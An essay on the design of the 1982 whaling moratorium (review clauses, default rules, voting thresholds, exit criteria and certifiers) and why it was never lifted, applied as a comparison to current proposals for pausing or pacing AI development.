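# Do temporary bans end? The 1982 whaling moratorium and proposed pauses on AI development

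## What makes a ban temporary

In 1982, members of the International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that sets the rules for whaling, voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling to zero. They promised to reconsider "by 1990 at the latest", in the words of the commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (the Schedule is the part of the whaling treaty that contains the limits). The limits are still zero in 2026. The promise was a review clause, which requires members to reconsider a measure by some date but does not by itself end it. The decision had no sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it, so the ban could continue past 1990 without a vote to extend it.

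Some members still want the moratorium to end. At the commission's meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, in September and October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four co-sponsors proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that Grenada, which had not sponsored the resolution, withdrew it.

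Several governments that backed the ban had presented it as temporary. Spain's delegate called it "just a temporary interruption of the activity" in 1982, and a year earlier the British delegation said it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013), by a Japanese fisheries scientist who favours managed whaling, quotes both statements. The US government's NOAA Fisheries page, *International Whaling Commission*, still describes the measure as "a temporary ban". The word moratorium fits all of these descriptions because it means a suspension that its makers present as temporary, whether or not it has an end date. The statements are decent evidence of what some delegates intended, but they had no power to end the ban.

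The same question now applies to artificial intelligence. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by US legislators Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause on AI research and development "as soon as possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He favours pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without necessarily halting it.

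### Five features to compare

Whether and when a temporary ban ends depends a good deal on five design features: its end date, default, decision rule, exit criterion and certifier.

An end date is the day on which a measure stops automatically. In legislation, the usual way to set one is a sunset clause. *There goes the sun* (2026), an introduction from West Virginia University's Knee Center, describes it as setting a date on which a law, agency or programme "will expire unless lawmakers formally renew it". A review clause is easily confused with a sunset clause because it also sets a date, but it requires only that the measure be reconsidered, and the measure may continue unchanged.

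Before the 1982 moratorium, the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1979) closed the Indian Ocean to commercial whaling for ten years, with a review after five. Members had to act to keep the ban beyond that, and the commission's *Amendments To The Schedule* (1989) extended it "until 24 October 1992 unless the Commission decides otherwise". In 1992 they extended it again, to 2002, as The Independent reported at the time. NOAA Fisheries still lists the Indian Ocean as a whale sanctuary. An end date therefore need not make a ban short, but in this case it meant that supporters had to win a vote every few years to keep the ban, whereas under the 1982 decision opponents have had to win one to end it.

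The default is whether a measure continues or lapses if nobody can agree on anything by the deadline. Under a sunset clause, the measure lapses on a set date unless it is renewed. Under a review clause, it continues past the date unless it is changed. The whaling ban shows how little anyone has to do to keep a measure in force when it continues by default. In July 1990, the year of the deadline, the commission moved the season dates in its catch tables forward, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1990). The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) records "no modifications" to the zero limits and again supplies new dates for the tables. These date changes were clerical, because the zero limits already applied to the 1985/86 season "and thereafter".

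The decision rule is the share of votes needed to renew, change or end a measure. Common rules are a simple majority, three quarters, and consensus, under which a single objection is enough to block a decision. The whaling commission needs a three-quarters majority to change its catch limits. The 1982 vote reached that majority, as the environmental news site Mongabay noted in an article on the ban's fortieth year. Lifting the ban would require the same majority, so since 1982 only the countries that want to resume whaling have needed to win one.

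An exit criterion is the stated condition that must be met before a banned activity may resume. For example, a council might close a beach until the bacteria count in the water falls below a fixed limit. The whaling decision requires the commission to carry out a "comprehensive assessment" of whale stocks and to "consider modification" of the ban, but it does not specify what finding would be sufficient. Morishita argues that the clause, if read without preconceptions, requires the commission to set catch limits above zero after its assessment. The wording does not require this, because a body can consider a change and decide against it. The British delegation came closer to a criterion in 1981, when it spoke of proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" that some whaling could safely resume, and of satisfactory methods of killing. But it said only that members "might" then consider lifting the ban.

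The certifier is the person or body that decides whether the exit criterion has been met. At the closed beach, the certifier is the health inspector who reads the water sample. The choice of certifier can matter as much as the criterion, because most criteria leave room for judgment. After 1982 the International Whaling Commission's scientists spent more than eight years on a method for setting safe catch limits, and the commission accepted it. But the commission had also agreed that an inspection and observation scheme must be in place before the ban could end, according to *The 'moratorium'*, an older page of its website. The scientists could certify the method, but the decision to end the ban stayed with the governments.

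Anthropic's recent delay has a different kind of certifier, the company itself. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it first wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which the company set its own standard. Representative Casar had already objected to such arrangements in September, saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry" (quoted in Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). His objection would apply however strict the company's standard was, because it concerns who certifies that the standard has been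 met.

### One set of preferences, different outcomes

The default and the decision rule work together, as a simple example shows. Suppose a body of 100 members has a ban in force and the deadline for a decision has arrived. Fifty-five members want the ban to end, 45 want to keep it, and all of them vote for what they want.

| Rule | Votes needed | Votes available | Result | Fewest supporters who can keep the ban |
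|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The ban continues unless three quarters vote to end it | 75 to end | 55 | Continues | 26 |
| (b) The ban lapses unless a majority renews it | 51 to renew | 45 | Lapses | 51 |
| (c) The ban lapses unless all agree to renew it | 100 to renew | 45 | Lapses | 100 |

The members' preferences are the same in every row. Under rule (a), the 55 members who want the ban to end are a majority but still fall 20 votes short. Under rules (b) and (c), the ban ends without those 55 having to persuade anyone.

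Rules (b) and (c) give the same result here, but they can give different results if opinion shifts. If 60 members wanted to keep the ban, it would survive under (b) and lapse under (c). Under (c) it would lapse even with 99 in favour, because a single member could end it by refusing to renew. The last column of the table gives the number of supporters a ban needs to survive, which ranges from about a quarter of the members to all of them.

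It would be easy to conclude from this that the default does all the work. It doesn't. If a simple majority can act in either direction and everyone votes, the default matters only when the vote is tied at 50 to 50. With any other split one side has its 51 votes, and it gets its way whatever the default is. Now suppose that any decision, whether to renew the ban or to end it, takes three quarters. If the ban has anywhere from 26 to 74 supporters, neither side can reach 75, and the default settles the matter. If any decision takes unanimity, the default settles everything from 1 supporter to 99. The more votes a decision takes, the more it matters what happens without one. (Real bodies also have abstentions, absent members and votes that nobody calls, all of which tend to help the default further.)

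The whaling record does not exactly follow this simplified example, in which there were 55 votes for ending the ban. In 2005 Japan proposed an amendment that would have lifted the whaling ban. It received 23 votes in favour and 29 against, with 5 abstentions, according to the International Whaling Commission's older page. Of the 52 members who voted yes or no, three quarters would have been 39 and a simple majority 27. The amendment fell short of both, so the three-quarters rule made no difference to the result, at least not directly. A lower threshold might have changed how hard each side lobbied.

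### Two ways to fail

A pause can fail by lasting too long or by ending too soon. People usually pause an activity to make time for something else, such as a scientific assessment, a set of rules or better safety methods. If the pause outlasts that work, or the work never finishes, everyone keeps losing the benefits of the activity for little or no extra safety. If the pause ends before the work is done, the activity resumes with much the same risks as before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", while "building it too fast is reckless". Lifland is more worried about stopping too briefly. In his group's model, Anthropic's six-week delay, during which other research continues, pushes back the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.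 He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. A ban that continues by default when nobody agrees is more likely to last too long, while one that lapses by default is more likely to end too soon.

People can also disagree about whether a ban has failed. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, told Mongabay that the whaling ban "has literally saved the great whales from extinction", and on that view its long duration is a success. Morishita points out that the commission's own scientists no longer consider most large whale species to be in danger of extinction, and he thinks the ban no longer fits the purpose stated in its text. Both could be right about the whales, but they disagree about what the ban was for, and a clearly written exit criterion would have made that harder to dispute.

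## What the whaling commission decided in 1982

Fifteen governments signed the treaty behind the whaling moratorium in Washington in December 1946 because they were worried that whalers would run out of whales. They wrote in the preamble to the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) that whalers had overfished one area and one species after another. They set out to conserve whale stocks and "thus make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The signatories saw these aims as connected, since they wanted to conserve whales in order to go on catching them. The treaty does not settle what should happen if most members come to want to conserve whales without developing the industry.

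Most of the limits on whaling are in the Schedule, which members can amend without negotiating a new treaty. Each member has one vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but a change to the Schedule needs the support of three quarters of the members voting yes or no. Changes must also be based on "scientific findings" and take into account the interests of the whaling industry and consumers of whale products.

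A government that loses the vote can still opt out by objecting within 90 days after the commission notifies it of the change. If it does, the others get at least another 90 days to object, and the change then binds only the governments that have not objected. A government can withdraw its objection at any time, but the treaty has no procedure for reinstating it. Governments may also license their nationals to kill whales for research, regardless of these limits. Any member can leave the treaty with about six months' notice.

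At the outset, whaling countries could block a new rule with just over a quarter of the votes, and if that failed, they could refuse to be bound by it.

### From a ten-year ban to an open-ended one

In June 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling, by 53 votes to none with three abstentions. Ten days after the conference closed, the United States put the same proposal to the whaling commission, which then had 14 members, and lost by six votes to four with four abstentions. Both counts come from the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982), the record of a US congressional hearing. A ten-year ban adopted in 1972 would presumably have expired in 1982, the year the commission adopted a ban with no end date.

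Gambell, the commission's secretary, writes in *Whither Whaling?* (1992) that the commission refused because members thought it more practical to regulate whaling by species and by stock (a population that managers treat as a unit, usually one species in one region). Much of what the commission's scientists knew about whales came from dead ones, and in 1972 they warned that without commercial catches it would be impossible to get some of the information they needed. Sumi, a Japanese professor of international law and a critic of the ban, quotes this warning in *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States* (1989).

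In 1974 the commission adopted stock-by-stock rules as a compromise. The rules depend on the maximum sustainable yield, which is the largest number of whales that whalers can take from a stock every year without shrinking it. A stock produces this yield at a particular size. If the stock is at or above that size, the catch limit can be at most 90% of the yield. If the stock is below it, the limit falls by a tenth for every 1% of shortfall, so a stock more than 10% short gets full protection.

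Suppose a stock is most productive at 10,000 whales, when it can sustain a catch of 200 a year. The annual catch limit is 180 if there are 10,000 whales, 90 if there are 9,500, and zero if there are 9,000. A 10% error in counting the whales can therefore make the difference between a full quota and none.

Nobody could count whales that accurately. In 1982 most of the commission's scientists concluded that earlier estimates of one stock off Peru had been two to six times too high. For other stocks they relied on the number of whales caught for a given amount of hunting effort. That figure tends to understate a decline, because whalers go wherever whales are still easy to find. Whaling countries held much of the better data and did not always share it. At the 1982 meeting the Seychelles complained that Japan had not let other scientists check the data behind its estimates of sperm whales in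 the North Pacific.

Sumi also quotes a complaint from the observer for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The observer thought most catches at the time were sustainable, and the American side regarded him as a help to the whalers. Yet he called it "disturbing" that the scientists were finding it harder to give advice because some countries were withholding data.

The stock-by-stock approach did reduce catches. Total commercial catch limits fell 73%, from about 46,000 whales for 1973 to about 12,400 for 1983. But the system needed good data from the countries it restrained, and it was hard to defend once other members stopped trusting that data.

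The result changed because the commission's membership grew. For most of the 1970s it had about 20 members, and eight to ten of them usually voted with Japan. A ban needed a three-quarters majority, so overcoming eight votes against it would have taken 24 in favor, more than the whole membership. In 1981 another proposed ban failed with 16 votes in favor, 8 against and three abstentions (Reuters, 1981). Eighteen countries joined between 1980 and 1982, most of them sympathetic to a ban, and the commission had 39 members by its 1982 meeting.

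Both sides pressured undecided countries. Craig Van Note, who spoke for 15 conservation and animal welfare groups at the hearing, said that Japan had threatened to stop buying Jamaica's coffee and had tied a $400 million farm investment programme to Brazil's vote. Jamaica did not attend the meeting, and Brazil voted no. Van Note was campaigning against Japan at the time, so his account calls for some caution. The United States also had ways to apply pressure, which it used mostly after the vote.

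### The vote in Brighton

The commission met in Brighton, England, from 19 to 24 July 1982, with five proposals to stop commercial whaling on its agenda. The leading supporters of a ban had agreed beforehand to back the Seychelles' proposal, titled "A Negotiated End to Commercial Whaling". It set the catch limit for every commercially hunted stock to zero, starting three years later, but despite its title it did not declare a ban.

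The staff report for the House Committee on Foreign Affairs explains how this scheme helped its supporters. Anyone who later wanted a catch limit above zero would have to win three quarters of the votes for each stock separately. The staff wrote that the scheme would "transfer the burden of proof to the whalers", and thought it would be harder to overturn than a moratorium. At least some of the people who worked for the ban in 1982 therefore understood how the voting rule would help them later.

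The 1982 decision came closest to having an end date when the Netherlands proposed an amendment that would have limited the halt to ten years. The Netherlands withdrew the amendment before the first vote, and the staff report gives no reason.

That first vote was in a committee of all the members and needed only a simple majority. A version with a two-year delay passed by 19 to 6, with nine abstentions. Supporters then had four days to draft a version that would hold a three-quarters majority in the final session. They went back to a three-year delay, partly to reassure members who feared that the whaling countries would leave the commission. They also added a promise of a review by 1990.

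The committee had recommended very low catch limits for 1983. In a trade with the whaling countries, the supporters of the ban agreed to abstain while those countries voted to raise the limits again. The limit for minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere, for example, rose from the recommended 2,467 to 7,072. Across all stocks, the increase came to about 6,000 whales. The supporters got no assurance in return that the whaling countries would accept the ban.

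The commission voted at 7:40 p.m. on 23 July, with 25 members in favour, seven against (Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union) and five abstaining (Chile, China, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland). With 32 members voting yes or no, the proposal needed 24 votes in favour. It would have failed if two of the abstaining countries had voted no, though the staff called the margin comfortable.

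Several of the countries that did not vote for the moratorium had a legal reason. The treaty requires changes to the Schedule to be based on science, and the commission's scientists had not recommended a general halt. Norway's delegate called the decision "an abdication of any scientific responsibility", and the Swiss delegate abstained partly for this reason. Supporters answered that the science was too uncertain to justify any catch limit above zero. That argument is reasonable for stocks with bad data, but weaker for the Antarctic minke whale, which even the Seychelles described as in no danger of extinction. Sumi points out that the ban covered these minkes but not the much more endangered bowhead whale, which Alaskan Inuit hunted for subsistence.

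### Paragraph 10(e), phrase by phrase

The decision added a two-sentence paragraph, 10(e), to the Schedule. The phrases below come from the International Whaling Commission's 1982 amendments.

The paragraph begins "Notwithstanding the other provisions of paragraph 10". Those provisions are the stock-by-stock rules of 1974, which members overrode but did not repeal. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) still contains them, including a sentence that permits commercial whaling on stocks near their most productive size.

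The zero catch limits apply to killing whales "for commercial purposes", so they do not cover subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples, for which the commission adopted separate rules at the same meeting. They apply to "all stocks", whether abundant or nearly extinct.

The limits start with the 1985/86 pelagic season and the 1986 coastal season, and the words "and thereafter" make the ban open-ended. Pelagic whaling takes place on the open sea, with factory ships. Its Antarctic season runs from November to April, so the date covers two years.

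The words "and thereafter" in the Schedule keep the limit at zero if members fail to agree on a new one. When members set limits season by season, a failure to agree left a stock with no legal limit. This happened the next day to minke whales in the north-eastern Atlantic. A proposal to set the 1983 limit at 1,606 whales fell one vote short of three quarters, and a proposal for 1,690 also failed. The stock therefore had no legal limit for the coming year, though Norway promised to stay within 1,690.

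An early version of the text, which the International Whaling Commission sent to governments in a circular on 6 August 1982, set the catch limits at zero "until the Commission decides otherwise". The Schedule as later printed omits this phrase. The phrase would probably have changed little, because the commission can always amend the Schedule, and doing so would have required a three-quarters majority with or without it.

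The review clause, in the second sentence, requires members to rely on "the best scientific advice" and makes 1990 the deadline for "a comprehensive assessment of the effects of this decision on whale stocks". Read literally, that means assessing what a few years without commercial whaling have done for the whales. This is an odd thing to assess, because anyone who wanted to resume whaling would need to know how many whales they could safely catch. The two questions overlap, but a good answer to the first could leave the second unanswered.

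Finally, the commission will "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits". It only has to consider these changes, so it could meet this duty in 1990 without changing anything.

Three things are missing from the paragraph, and in each case the commission had a model to hand.

- **An end date.** The Indian Ocean sanctuary had one, and the Dutch amendment would have given the moratorium one too.
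- **A population threshold.** The 1974 rules, a few lines higher up in the same paragraph, have precise ones. A stock that recovers to within 10% of its most productive size qualifies for whaling again. Paragraph 10(e) has no figure that would end the ban for any stock.
- **A certifier.** Under the 1974 rules the commission classifies stocks "according to the advice of the Scientific Committee". Paragraph 10(e) mentions scientific advice too, but nobody has the job of declaring that the whales have recovered or that the assessment is complete.

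The commission had also passed open-ended bans before 1982. In 1979 it banned factory ships from taking any large whales except minkes, with no end date or review date. In 1981 it set most sperm whale limits to zero until it decided otherwise. Members had by then written bans both with and without end dates, so the missing end date in 1982 is unlikely to have been an oversight.

### Where the "five years" come from

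People often describe the moratorium as a five-year ban that the commission later extended, but it never had a term to extend.

The five-year figure probably comes from counting the time between late 1985, when the first season with zero limits began, and the 1990 deadline for the review, which is about five years. Someone who mistakes that deadline for an end date will conclude that the ban was due to expire in 1990 and that somebody must have prolonged it. This explanation is an inference from the dates. In the House staff's account of the debate, nobody proposed a five-year ban, and the only fixed term to come up was the Dutch one of ten years.

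On the last day of the meeting, the delegates showed that they knew the difference between a review and an expiry date. Britain wanted to limit a new subcommittee on aboriginal whaling to 1983 to 1986, after which members would have had to renew it. Denmark's delegate preferred not to have it expire in 1986 and offered the moratorium's review wording as a substitute. Members accepted, with Britain voting against. As a result, the rules on aboriginal whaling have the same review clause as the moratorium, with an assessment by 1990 at the latest. Those rules, like the moratorium, were still in the Schedule in 2018.

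### A pause or an end

Even if the text did not make the ban temporary, the people who voted for it might have meant it to be. The evidence about their intent is mixed.

Morishita collects statements that treat the halt as a pause. Besides the British and Spanish ones, he quotes Sweden's delegate, who said in 1979 that his country was "prepared to discuss opening of whaling after the moratorium based on scientific results". In 1982 the Seychelles and St Lucia insisted that the proposal was about catch limits and was not a ban. Morishita takes this as a sign that they did not mean to end whaling for good. Their statements can also be read as describing the legal technique, which the House staff thought would make the decision harder to reverse.

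In Washington, people who had worked for the decision spoke of it as an ending. Don Bonker, who chaired the House hearing in September 1982, said it would in effect "bring an end to all commercial whaling". John Byrne, the head of the US delegation, called it a "cessation", though he also mentioned the review. The staff report treats whaling as a dying industry. Outsiders mostly understood the decision the same way. Reuters' *International Whaling Commission's (IWC) Vote to Ban Commercial Whaling Upsets Japanese* (1982) calls it a "phased ban", and Japan's delegate told the meeting that the proposal amounted to a "total moratorium".

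Neither set of quotations is neutral. Morishita was arguing for a return to whaling, and Bonker and Byrne were speaking to an audience that wanted a victory. But the Seychelles itself took both positions within a single week, titling its proposal as an end to whaling while its delegate presented it as only a catch limit. This ambiguity probably helped, because governments that wanted whaling to stop could vote for the zero limits, and those that wanted a scientific pause could point to the review. If supporters had had to choose between a ten-year pause and a permanent ban, they might well have lost one of these groups, and with it the three-quarters majority.

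### The objections

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union used their right to object. For all other members, the paragraph took effect on 3 February 1983, according to the International Whaling Commission's notes on the amendment. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had voted against it but did not object, so it bound them too. Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983. Norway and the Soviet Union did not withdraw theirs, so it does not bind Norway or Russia.

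That left Japan, which had a legal right to continue whaling and intended to do so. The treaty provided no way to press Japan to stop, but US law did. Under the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, a country whose whaling undermined the commission's conservation work would automatically lose at least half of its fishing allocation in US waters, which extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. The Pelly Amendment also allowed the president to ban imports of fish from that country. Both laws took effect once the US secretary of commerce made a formal finding, known as certification.

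Japan stood to lose a lot of money from US sanctions. Bonker told the hearing that the United States imported about $321 million worth of Japanese fishery products in 1981, and that the fish landed from US waters were worth $425 million. According to Van Note, Japan and the Soviet Union had exceeded their minke quotas in 1974 and gave way after President Ford threatened to embargo their fish. At the hearing, Byrne was reluctant to use the sanctions over a lesser dispute about harpoons because he wanted to keep them at full strength for the moratorium.

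Sumi writes that Japan accepted the moratorium in 1984 "under strong U.S. diplomatic pressure". It withdrew its objection in stages, for pelagic whaling from May 1987, for coastal minke and Bryde's whales from October 1987, and for coastal sperm whales from April 1988. Its last commercial whaling company dissolved in November 1987. The treaty does not let a government renew an objection, so Japan could not get its exemption back if the fishing rights turned out to be worth less than it had hoped.

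By 1988 Japan's fishing allocation in US waters was zero. In February of that year the commerce secretary certified Japan for sanctions because it had begun killing whales under research permits. President Reagan imposed the fishing sanction in April, although there was no allocation left to cut, and decided against an embargo on Japanese fish.

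## Why the whaling ban was never lifted

By 1988 nearly all commercial whaling had stopped, and the commission had two years left to carry out the review it had promised. Its scientists took on a broader and more useful job than the 1982 text required. They set out to estimate the size and trend of the main stocks and to design a replacement for the failed rules of 1974.

In early results from 1989, the scientists found some species more depleted than expected. Japan's delegation disputed the estimates, although the surveys behind them had used Japanese ships and largely Japanese money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Survival Questioned*.

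In May 1990 a British minister told Parliament that the commission would consider the review of the moratorium that July (Hansard, 1990). When members met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, the scientists had not finished their work, and members left the zero catch limits in place. Gambell, the commission's secretary, explained in *Whither Whaling?* that the work had taken longer than anyone planned, "so that the 1990 deadline has come and gone".

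Nothing happened as a result, because missing a review date did not put the ban at risk.

### A formula for safe catches

The 1974 rules had failed because they required data that nobody had. Several scientists designed competing replacements and tested them on simulated whale populations. In 1991 the commission's Scientific Committee chose the one proposed by Justin Cooke. It became the core of the Revised Management Procedure, a method for setting catch limits using only records of past catches and counts from surveys at sea.

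The central formula gives the catch limit that would apply if scientists knew everything about a stock. Huseby and Aldrin (2006), in *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, give it with its usual constants:

Catch limit = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P, or zero if D is 0.54 or less.

P is the number of whales alive now, and D is that number as a share of the population before whaling began. μ is productivity, meaning how fast the stock can grow, which the procedure assumes is between 0 and 0.05. The formula allows no catch from a stock below 54% of its original size, a cut-off the commission raised from the 50% in Cooke's version.

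For example, two stocks might each have had 20,000 whales before whaling, with μ at 0.02. The healthy one now has 16,000 whales, so D is 0.80 and the annual limit is 3 × 0.02 × (0.80 − 0.54) × 16,000, or about 250 whales. The depleted one has 8,000, so D is 0.40 and the limit is zero until the stock passes 10,800.

Even then the catch limit rises slowly, reaching only about seven at 11,000 whales. This gradual change replaces the sudden drop in the 1974 rules. If the healthy stock turned out to have 14,400 whales instead of 16,000, its limit would fall from 250 to about 156.

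A catch of 250 is more than the healthy stock can replace. In the population model that goes with the formula, the stock grows each year by 1.4184 × μ × P × (1 − D²), which is about 163 whales. The stock therefore shrinks, and the catch limit shrinks with it, until the catch equals the growth. This happens when 3 × (D − 0.54) equals 1.4184 × (1 − D²), which puts D at about 0.75, with roughly 15,000 whales and a catch of 187 a year. Because μ cancels out of this equation, a slow-growing stock settles at the same share of its original size as a fast-growing one, though it takes longer. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, found much the same in simulations with imperfect surveys, where slow-growing stocks settled at around 74% but took about 300 years to get there.

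Nobody knows D or μ, so the procedure considers the whole range of possible values for both, and allows for surveys that overcount by as much as two thirds. It weights each combination by how well it fits the survey counts, but deliberately gives those counts much less influence than a statistician normally would. This produces a range of possible catch limits, each with a probability. The actual limit is the one with about 41% of the probability below it, slightly under the midpoint. If the procedure estimates at least a 41% chance that a stock is under the cut-off, the catch limit is therefore zero.

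The procedure also lowers the catch limit by default if more than ten years pass without a new whale survey. The limit falls every year until it reaches zero or someone supplies new data. Whalers who want to keep hunting therefore have to make sure the surveys continue.

The scientists tried to make the procedure fail by simulating surveys that were 50% too high, past catches that were twice the reported number, and disasters that halved the population every fifty years on average. Morishita reports that Doug Butterworth, a fisheries scientist on the committee, said almost all the world's fisheries would have to close if they were managed this way. The 1982 text lacked a precise criterion for ending the ban, and the procedure could have served as one for any given stock.

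### Accepted but not used

The commission accepted a draft of the procedure at its 1992 meeting in Glasgow and listed further steps to complete before anyone could use it. By then Norway and Iceland had lost patience. As the meeting opened, Norway announced that it would resume hunting minke whales the next year, which its objection to the moratorium allowed. Iceland, which had no such objection, said it was leaving the commission. The Los Angeles Times' *Norway, Iceland to Hunt Whales Again* (1992) also quotes Britain's fisheries minister, John Gummer, who told the meeting that the burden of proof "must rest with those who say they want to continue with whaling". The American delegate supported the work on the new procedure but wanted to wait another year before deciding whether to lift the ban.

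In 1993 the scientists unanimously recommended the finished version. Several delegations praised it at that year's meeting in Kyoto, but the commission did not adopt it. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the committee, resigned. In his letter, which Morishita reprints in full, he wrote that the commission's reasons "were nothing to do with science". He asked what the point of having a scientific committee was if governments treated its unanimous advice "with such contempt". He also accused some delegates of quoting the committee's report out of context to make their refusal look scientific.

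Hammond's account is mostly convincing, but some scientific doubts remained. The US National Marine Fisheries Service commissioned its own peer review that October, and its *Whaling* (1994) summarises the findings. The reviewers thought the formula looked "robust and conservative" and could safely be used for a short period, but they wanted more simulation trials before they would fully trust it. The agency's preliminary view was that the commission should adopt the procedure in principle but calculate no quotas until those trials were done. This supports a delay of perhaps a year or two.

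The International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure in May 1994, at Puerto Vallarta in Mexico, but its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) barred anyone from using the procedure until members had written a complete management scheme into the Schedule. The scheme had to include an effective system of inspection and observation, and arrangements to keep total catches within the limits. Members added that nothing in the resolution approved any activity contrary to the moratorium.

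The wording mattered because adding anything to the Schedule takes a three-quarters vote, so using a formula that a computer could apply now depended on another political agreement.

Some observers still thought the ban was nearly over, and *Whales for missiles*, a report in the animal-protection newspaper Animal People, put its end "perhaps less than a year away". But at the same meeting, members voted 23 to 1, with 6 abstentions, to create a whale sanctuary in the Southern Ocean around Antarctica, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Final Press Release* (1994). The ban there applies whatever the condition of the stocks. Within a few days, the commission had accepted a method for setting safe catches and closed the world's main whaling ground.

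### Twelve years of talks about inspection

The talks on the inspection scheme ran from 1994 to 2006. According to an older page on the International Whaling Commission's website, delegates in 2001 still disagreed about how many international observers there should be, how to track whaling ships, how quickly whalers should report their catches, and who should pay for the scheme. They had also not settled whether to keep a DNA register, which would hold a genetic profile of every legally killed whale so that inspectors could test whether meat in a market came from one of them.

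Meanwhile, members tried to negotiate a broader deal. In 1997 Ireland suggested allowing closely monitored whaling near the coast by communities with a long tradition of it. In return, the rest of the ocean would become a sanctuary, and whaling countries would give up research whaling and the international trade in whale products. In its annual report for 1999, the International Whaling Commission (2000) called agreement on this package "extremely difficult".

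The most complete attempt to end the moratorium came in 2004 from the commission's chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark. His package combined the catch formula with national inspectors and observers, DNA registers and a committee to report violations. For an initial period, such as five years, countries would have been allowed to whale only in their own waters. Fischer also proposed giving the moratorium its first end date by amending paragraph 10(e) so that it would become "invalid on a specific day".

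Some governments saw the package as a good basis for further work, and others rejected it. The critics thought the checks on catches and the rules on animal welfare were too weak, and they objected to how it shared the costs. Some also objected to any link between adopting the scheme and lifting the ban. A better inspection scheme could have answered the other complaints, but not this one, because it wasn't about the scheme's contents.

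By the 2005 meeting the working group had no finished text, and Japan's attempt to adopt a scheme and lift the ban together failed. Members then voted on how to continue. A proposal from Denmark and South Korea failed, with 2 votes in favour, 26 against and 27 abstentions. A rival proposal from Germany, Ireland and South Africa passed with 25 in favour and 3 against, while 28 members, half of those present, abstained on whether to hold more meetings. In 2006 the working group reported that the talks were at an impasse and recommended no further work. Morishita counts more than 40 meetings on the scheme.

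### A majority without effect

At the same 2006 meeting, in St Kitts and Nevis, supporters of whaling finally won a vote. Members adopted, by a majority of one, a declaration that the moratorium "was clearly intended as a temporary measure" and "is no longer necessary". The declaration was a non-binding resolution, which needed only a simple majority, so the ban stayed in force.

This time, unlike in 2005, a simple majority rule might have been enough to lift the ban, since more members called the ban unnecessary than defended it. Some governments that voted for the declaration might have hesitated to approve actual quotas. Still, the vote is the clearest case in the commission's history of a majority that wanted to lift the ban but was too small to do so.

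The near-tie led both sides to seek a compromise, and after more than two years of negotiation, the chair and vice-chair proposed one in 2010. The commission would accept whaling by Japan, Norway and Iceland for ten years and bring it under the commission's control. In exchange, those countries would catch substantially fewer whales. Paragraph 10(e) would stay in the Schedule. Australia opposed the deal, campaigners attacked it as the end of the moratorium, and it failed.

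Morishita argues that if opponents of whaling had cared most about the number of whales killed, they should have accepted the compromise. He says they didn't because campaign groups raise money from the conflict, and because opposing whaling does most governments no political harm at home, while a compromise would have done them a good deal. The second point is probably partly right. But the whaling countries, his own side, also had a tolerable alternative to a deal. Norway was whaling under its objection and Japan under research permits. Iceland had rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium, after a 19 to 18 vote recorded in the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002). By leaving and rejoining, it gained the exemption it had not claimed in 1982. These arrangements were awkward, but they relieved the pressure that might have forced a deal, because each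 whaling country could go on whaling and the other members could keep a ban that was intact on paper.

Japan's arrangement became harder to maintain in 2014, when the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic research programme did not meet the treaty's terms for scientific whaling. At the commission's meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, in September 2018, Japan proposed to clear the way for catch limits for abundant stocks and to make the Schedule easier to amend. The proposal failed by 27 votes to 41. Members instead adopted the Florianópolis Declaration by 40 votes to 27. It reaffirmed the moratorium and described commercial whaling as no longer a necessary economic activity. Like the St Kitts declaration, it was not binding, but this time the majority wanted to keep the moratorium, which would stay in force without a binding vote.

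Japan announced its withdrawal from the whaling treaty in December 2018, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. It now hunts only in its own waters. Its Antarctic whaling, which conservationists had fought hardest against, ended when it left the treaty, but the moratorium no longer binds it at home.

Japan's departure also removed a vote for change. Antigua and Barbuda brought its resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales to Hobart in 2026 with Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo as co-sponsors, none of which is a major whaling country. Alberts reports that Grenada withdrew the resolution on the last day, so no vote showed how much support it had.

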